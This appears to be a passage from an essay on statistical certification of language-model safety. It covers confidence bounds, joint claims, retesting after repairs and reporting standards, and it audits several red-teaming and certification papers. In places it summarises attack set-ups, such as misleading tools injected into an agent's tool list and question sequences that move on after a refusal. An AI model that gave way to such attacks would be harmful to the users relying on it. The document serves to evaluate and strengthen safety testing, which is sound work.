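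CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings. On fresh test data, every certified prompt from either method stayed within its limit. Jawad and colleagues repeated the whole CRISP procedure on 50 random splits of one dataset. With a limit of 20 percent, it certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit on test data. With a limit of 30 percent, it certified a prompt on all 50 splits, and all 50 prompts met the limit.

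This is a weak test of the 90 percent guarantee. The average missed-attack rates were 9 and 15 percent, so most prompts were far below their limits, and the splits all came from the same pool of examples. The caution also means that more harmless messages are blocked. In one setting with a 10 percent limit, CRISP's prompt missed only 2 percent of attacks but let through 58 percent of harmless messages, compared with 84 percent for the prompt from CPS.

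Limits of 10 to 30 percent are also far above the 1 percent in the running example. The largest certification sample contains 903 attacks. With 20 candidates and 90 percent confidence, a prompt could miss at most one of those attacks and still get a "below 1 percent" certificate.

### Each certificate or all of them at once?

A set of certificates can be valid one by one and still be likely to contain a mistake. If an evaluator issues 50 independent certificates at 99 percent confidence, the probability that at least one bound is false can be as high as

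$$1-0.99^{50}=0.39.$$

If 50 independent tests are each run at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one produces a false certificate can reach 92 percent. If the tests are run at 99 percent confidence and are not independent, that chance is at most 50 percent, the sum of the 50 separate 1 percent chances.

The kind of coverage a reader needs depends on the claim. A buyer who chose one model before any testing can rely on that model's own confidence level. A company that says all 50 of its models fail on fewer than 1 percent of prompts is making a joint claim. To make that claim with 95 percent confidence, it needs 99.9 percent confidence for each model, which takes 688 prompts per model with no failures.

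Simultaneous coverage also protects a reader who chooses after seeing the results. If all 50 bounds are true, the one the reader picks is true, however they picked it. The false coverage rate is a looser standard that allows a small share of the selected bounds to be false. That may be enough for someone who buys many models but not for someone who buys one.

Developers can overlook that they are making a joint claim when the tests are spread over time. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes a system that improves the grading instructions for a language model judge and certifies each edit with several bounds at once. The system divides the permitted error among the bounds for that edit. The paper notes that a joint claim about several rounds of edits requires dividing the error among all the bounds in those rounds.

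### Testing again after a repair

Most developers whose model fails a test try to fix the model before testing it again. Littlewood and Wright studied this kind of retesting for the reactor shutdown software. To meet its target of one failure per 1,000 demands, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without failing. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so after a failure the utility company had to remove the fault and start a new test.

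One proposal was to repeat the same test after a failure. Littlewood and Wright show that this isn't always cautious. It gives the software no credit for the demands it handled correctly before it failed, but it also ignores the failure itself. A failure on one of the first few demands is good reason to suspect that the software has other faults.

Their alternative keeps all the results. They start from a uniform prior and calculate the total number of demands needed to meet the target after a given number of failures, assuming the repairs made no difference. The totals are 4,602 with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. The classical calculation requires one more demand in each case. The next test's length is the total for the failures so far, minus the demands already run.

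| First failure on demand | Clean demands required in the next test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Demand 2,033 is the break-even point. An earlier failure makes the next test longer than the first, and a later one makes it shorter.

Littlewood and Wright also work through a case with two failures. The first comes on demand 1,200, so the next test needs 6,635 minus 1,200, or 5,435 demands. They print 5,335, which is a subtraction error. The second comes 2,500 demands later, after 3,700 in total, so the third test needs 8,402 minus 3,700, or 4,702 demands, as they print.

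In the running example, the classical method requires 299 prompts with no failures or 473 with one. A model that fails on prompt 40 would therefore need 433 more prompts without a failure after its repair. The break-even point is a failure on prompt 174, which leaves 299 prompts, as many as a new run would need.

The failure's position must be counted in the random order in which the tester drew the prompts. The reactor engineers found it convenient to run similar demands in batches, and a tester may send prompts to a model in batches by topic. The first failure found is then not necessarily the first in the random order. Littlewood and Wright solve this by finishing the whole test and using only the totals. One failure in 4,602 demands leads to a second test of 2,033 demands, and one failure in that leads to a third of 1,767.

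### Does the rule keep its confidence level?

A tester who checks after every prompt can stop at these same totals of 299, 473, 628 and 773 prompts, so Littlewood and Wright's rule has the same weakness as optional stopping. The table shows the chance that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent gets a false certificate if repairs don't change that rate.

| Attempts so far | Same 299-prompt test each time | Littlewood and Wright's rule, classical totals | Betting test |
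|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 percent | 5.0 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 2 | 9.7 percent | 7.6 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 3 | 14.1 percent | 9.3 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 4 | 18.4 percent | 10.7 percent | 4.9 percent |

Their rule clearly improves on repeating the same test, but only the betting test keeps the error rate below 5 percent. From a Bayesian point of view, the rule has no such problem if the uniform prior fairly describes what the assessor believed, because the posterior doesn't depend on when the tester stopped.

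Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, which makes the rule stricter. If the requirement is a 99 percent chance of no failures in the next 46 demands, the first test is still 4,602 demands long, but the total with one failure rises to 9,229. A failure on demand 1,000 then leads to a second test of 8,229 demands, and a failure on the last demand leads to one of 4,627, slightly longer than the first. They prove that under this version a failure always lengthens the next test, as long as the prediction covers more than one demand.

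### Is a repaired system a new system?

One objection is that the repaired software is a different system, so the earlier version's results don't apply to it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents that work through a task in several stages, takes this view. It includes the model version in a certificate's scope, so the certificate lapses when the developer upgrades the model.

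Littlewood and Wright reply that a failure is evidence about more than the fault that caused it. It may be a sign of a careless development team, a badly organised process or an excessively complex design, and fixing the fault changes none of these. If the company scraps the software and the same team writes a replacement, they think the old failure should still count somewhat against the new software.

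They also give no credit for the repair itself. Faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they contribute to a system's failure rate, so removing one may make almost no difference. Without evidence of how much the repaired fault contributed, the safe assumption is that the failure rate has stayed the same.

Littlewood and Wright's approach works well for early failures and less well for late ones. When the first failure comes on demand 4,602, their basic rule cuts the next test to 2,033 demands, which counts the old version's successes in favor of the new one. That is hard to justify if the repair might have introduced a worse fault. They admit that their model leaves out this possibility and that a realistic one would have to be more conservative. The betting test has the same problem, because wealth won on a good version could help to certify a bad one. The risk seems greater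 for language models, because retraining to fix one kind of reply can change many others.

A developer can allow for repairs that don't work by restarting the count of clean prompts with each version and giving each new version a smaller share of the permitted error. Voráček's method of dividing the error among repeated looks also works here, and gives version j 5 percent divided by j(j + 1). The first version then needs 368 fresh, clean prompts, the second 477, and the third 546. The chance of ever issuing a false certificate is at most 5 percent, whether the repairs help, do nothing or make the model worse. A good model is only slightly less likely to pass at the first attempt. One that fails on 0.1 percent of prompts has a 69 percent chance, compared with 74 percent on the ordinary 299-prompt test.

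## Do published certificates say enough for their 95 percent to be checked?

Published certificates usually let a reader recompute the bound. They rarely show whether the tester ran the test once or several times, and the 95 percent confidence level also depends on that.

Four papers show how much disclosure varies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the program behind the email-leak result and applies it to five models and three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. It defines a prompt as risky if the model has more than a 10 percent chance of giving a bad reply, and bounds the share of risky prompts.

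*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tests AI agents that must choose the right software tool while a program keeps adding misleading ones to the list. A trial lasts up to ten rounds, and the agent fails if it makes one wrong choice. The table also covers the driving tests by Chaudhary and colleagues, and *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), which tests a fault detector in a simulator without a language model.

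| | Wadhwa and colleagues | Yeon and colleagues | Chaudhary and colleagues (driving) | Zhu and Chang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Recipe, size and random seed | Generator's instructions, word lists and five seeds | A program for each test | Simulator code and seed ranges |
| Sample size | 300 prompts per task, drawn before any verification | 1,000 trials, chosen by looking at how the interval narrowed | 200 scenes, written into the program | 20 components that passed a preset data check |
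| End of test | After all 300 | After five batches of 200 | At the number in the program | After a fixed schedule |
| Results | 15 intervals, each at 95 and 99 percent | 80 main bounds, plus many variants | 12 intervals | One safety claim, plus separate hypotheses |
| Earlier or discarded runs, in the main text | No mention | No mention | No mention | At least 15 development runs |
| Bound | Two-sided | One-sided, upper limit on success | Two-sided | One-sided, upper limit on false fault reports |
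| Coverage | Each interval separately | Each bound separately | Each interval separately | The one safety claim |
| Meaning given to the 95 percent | Confidence that at least a stated share is risky | Highest success rate "consistent with the observed failures" | Probability that the interval contains the true rate | Exact upper confidence bound |

"No mention" is not a sign of misconduct. A researcher who ran a test once may not think to report it.

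### What a reader can check from the paper

A reader who knows the number of trials and failures can redo the arithmetic. Yeon and colleagues make this easy by giving the success rate for each batch. In one of their two hardest tests, the rates were 13, 18, 18, 20 and 21 percent. They average 18 percent, which gives the published upper bound of 20 percent.

The same check reveals a problem in the driving tests. Chaudhary and colleagues report 200 samples per test, but one of their accuracy figures is 83.2 percent. With 200 samples, 166 correct answers would be 83.0 percent and 167 would be 83.5 percent. They also report an interval of 50 to 62 percent, which is narrower than 200 samples allow. Both results fit a sample of 250. This may be a simple reporting error, and checking a run log would settle the question.

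Recomputing a bound can also show whether it is one-sided. Jawad and colleagues print their formula, which puts all the permitted error on the upper side, so their bound is one-sided. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives only a "Clopper–Pearson 95% upper limit" of 2.1 percent for one event in 261. A one-sided limit would be 1.8 percent, so 2.1 percent must be the upper end of a two-sided interval.

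That limit describes how often certified systems broke their error limit on separate test data, which is useful for a buyer to know. The systems decline to answer when they are unsure. The 261 cases come from repeating the procedure on the same configurations with five random seeds, so they are not independent, and the 2.1 percent is probably too low.

Readers can also check joint claims. Wadhwa and colleagues state with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in the email task are risky for each of the five models. Each lower limit has a permitted error of 2.5 percent, so the guaranteed confidence for all five together is only 87.5 percent. Their 99 percent intervals support a better claim, that at least 40.8 percent of the prompts are risky for every model, with 97.5 percent confidence.

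The paper's introduction applies the 42 percent figure to all tasks, but its results contradict this. The lower limit is 27 percent for one model on insecure code and 14 percent for another on toxicity.

The upper ends of these intervals also need careful reading. For the model Qwen3-4B on insecure code, BEAVER classified 103 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and left 143 undecided. The published interval runs from 29 to 40 percent, but it counts undecided prompts as not risky. If they were all risky, the upper end would be 86 percent. Wadhwa and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but a reader who sees only the interval could mistake 40 percent for an upper bound on the share of risky prompts.

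Yeon and colleagues write that their bounds stay below the success rate on an unmodified list of tools for every model and defence they tested. The two hardest tests support this claim, but the paper's tables also show exceptions. For example, one defence raises the bound for one kind of attack to 88 percent, above the lower bounds on success with the unmodified list, which range from 69 to 75 percent.

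### When the wording goes beyond the method

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies how often models give dangerous help during a conversation. It defines precisely how a program picks each question, including a version that moves to a milder question after the model refuses. Its main figure, a lower bound "as high as 70%" for the worst model, is the highest of many lower bounds, so the confidence level of a single interval does not automatically apply to it.

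They also say that an interval from 40 to 60 percent would mean that at least 40 percent of the possible question sequences can produce a catastrophic reply. That holds if every sequence is equally likely. If the program favours some sequences, a small share of all the possible sequences could account for 40 percent of the draws.

The method puts limits on the attack rate, but an article for general readers with the same title, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, describes it as "assigning a probability to an attack rate", which would require a prior. The article also criticises benchmarks for lacking confidence bounds on "worst-case conversational risks", but the method's bounds cover an average over conversations, and the worst conversation could be far more dangerous.

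### What a reader needs the records for

Yeon and colleagues chose 1,000 trials because the interval for one test had narrowed from 9.4 percentage points at 500 trials to 6.3 at 1,000, and doubling the number again would have gained little. If they decided this in a pilot and then ran 1,000 fresh trials, the ordinary bound is valid. If the 1,000 include the pilot trials, the sample size depended on the results, and the ordinary guarantee doesn't cover that. The effect is probably small, because they were looking at the interval's width and not at whether the result was good.

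Nazeri and colleagues plotted Clopper-Pearson bounds as samples accumulated and found that the bounds jump instead of improving steadily. A reader therefore needs to know whether the tester was watching such a plot when the test ended.

Readers also can't tell from a paper whether other conditions were met, such as the rule by Chaudhary and colleagues that no tool in the test may store replies between trials.

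| Condition | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The bound is correct, and one-sided or two-sided as stated | The paper |
| Joint claims use a stricter level | The paper |
| Prompts come from the stated distribution | The code and the random seed |
| The tester fixed the sample size in advance | A dated plan that someone else holds |
| Earlier answers did not affect later prompts | A log of every prompt in order, with the seed |
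| The judge kept one standard and no memory | A log of the judge's version and inputs |
| Nobody replaced prompts or discarded a run | Someone with access to all records of the model's use |
| The tested model is the one on sale | Someone with access to the deployed model |

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Publishing the seed lets others recreate the prompts, but it doesn't show that the tester tried only one seed. It is safer if someone else supplies the seed, for example from a public lottery draw, after the tester has registered the plan.

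Logs have a similar gap, because a developer can leave out a whole run. An outside evaluator working inside the company could find the missing run, but only with access to the model's usage records, not just a folder of finished evaluations. The evaluator also needs permission to publish the number of runs, because the buyer is no better informed if the evaluator has seen ten runs but may discuss only one.

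Having someone else repeat the test once, on new prompts from the same distribution, avoids much of this problem, because it no longer matters how many runs the developer discarded. Wadhwa and colleagues verify 300 prompts in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model. Their method needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies often keep private. The 299-prompt test needs only the replies, so a buyer with ordinary access could run it.

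### A claim fixed in advance

Before the final run, Zhu and Chang wrote down that they would call the detector safe only if the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its rate of false fault reports was at most 20 percent. The detector made no false reports on 20 components, which gives a bound of 13.9 percent. With one false report, the bound would have been 21.6 percent and the claim would have failed.

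Zhu and Chang also decided in advance what to count. The same results can be divided into 54 smaller units with no false reports, which gives an upper bound of 5.4 percent instead of 13.9 percent. But units from the same component are related, so the formula would overstate how much evidence they provide. Zhu and Chang therefore report the 5.4 percent only as a description and keep the 13.9 percent as the safety result.

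Their records include the seeds they used, 200 seeds they reserved but never used, and an analysis they withdrew. They report 15 development runs with saved timings and say this count excludes untimed exploratory work. They also list a conclusion that readers should not draw from each type of result. For example, meeting the 20 percent limit does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

Published certificates lack one thing readers need to check the 95 percent, which is independent evidence of when the rule was frozen. They include hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits a file, so readers can confirm that the files match the frozen versions. But they name no public registry or outside timestamp, so readers have to trust the publisher about the date. A registry would also have to show every plan a developer files. Otherwise a developer could register 20 plans and publish only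 the one that worked.

### A model certificate

For the running example, a certificate could read as follows.

> The tester drew 299 prompts independently from distribution D and ran model M once on each, with the attached version and settings. Judge J found no failures. The one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.997 percent. A model that fails on 1 percent or more of prompts from D would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing this test. That 5 percent is not the probability that model M fails that often. Before drawing any prompts, the tester registered the sample size, the distribution, the judge and the rule for passing. The tester planned one certification run, made one, and replaced no prompts. The attached log lists all practice runs. This certificate covers only this model version, distribution and judge, and its 95 percent confidence level does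 not apply jointly with other certificates.

Certificates based on other procedures need to include different details. A tester who used the betting test would state the bet and explain that the error limit holds no matter when testing stops. A developer who chose among ten checkpoints would report that there were ten and give the stricter confidence level used for each.

A certificate should state the judge's accuracy separately if the tester has checked it. In the tool-selection paper, two of the researchers re-marked 200 outcomes without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 93 percent of the time. Correcting for the judge's mistakes lowered one upper bound from 20 to 15 percent, a larger change than the two points the bound had added for sampling error. The correction is uncertain because it is based on two mistakes in 40 outcomes.

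### Is this too much to ask?

Some research papers do say enough. Yeon and colleagues report 18 percent success in 1,000 trials, and selective reporting is not a plausible explanation for the low figure. If the true rate were 25 percent, the chance of a result that low would be less than one in a million. A certificate just below its target is much more vulnerable to selective reporting, since a borderline model has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten runs.

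The computing and storage needs are modest. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 ten-round trials in about 3.5 hours on four graphics processors, and the saved files from Zhu and Chang's final experiment take up about 24 megabytes. Staff time to keep complete records would cost more, as would human judges where a test needs them.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because a full log could reveal unreleased models, security weaknesses or users' data. Zhu and Chang warn that detailed records from a real system could expose sensitive behaviour, and they recommend restricting access or publishing only totals. For a certificate, the public would often need only the number of runs and their results, while an evaluator checks the full log in private.

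Publishing the prompts also lets a developer train the next model on them. Drawing fresh prompts helps only if the distribution is varied enough. Wadhwa and colleagues generate 4,096 insecure-code prompts from 32 pieces of code, so a developer could prepare for all of them. The tester could publish a hash of the distribution and show the distribution itself only to an evaluator, but then buyers couldn't judge whether the prompts resemble their own use.

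It therefore makes sense to ask for more disclosure when someone will rely on the certificate. A research paper can give the sample size, the number of failures, the type of bound and one sentence about other runs. A developer who uses a certificate to justify releasing a model should also register the plan and let an outsider inspect the full log.
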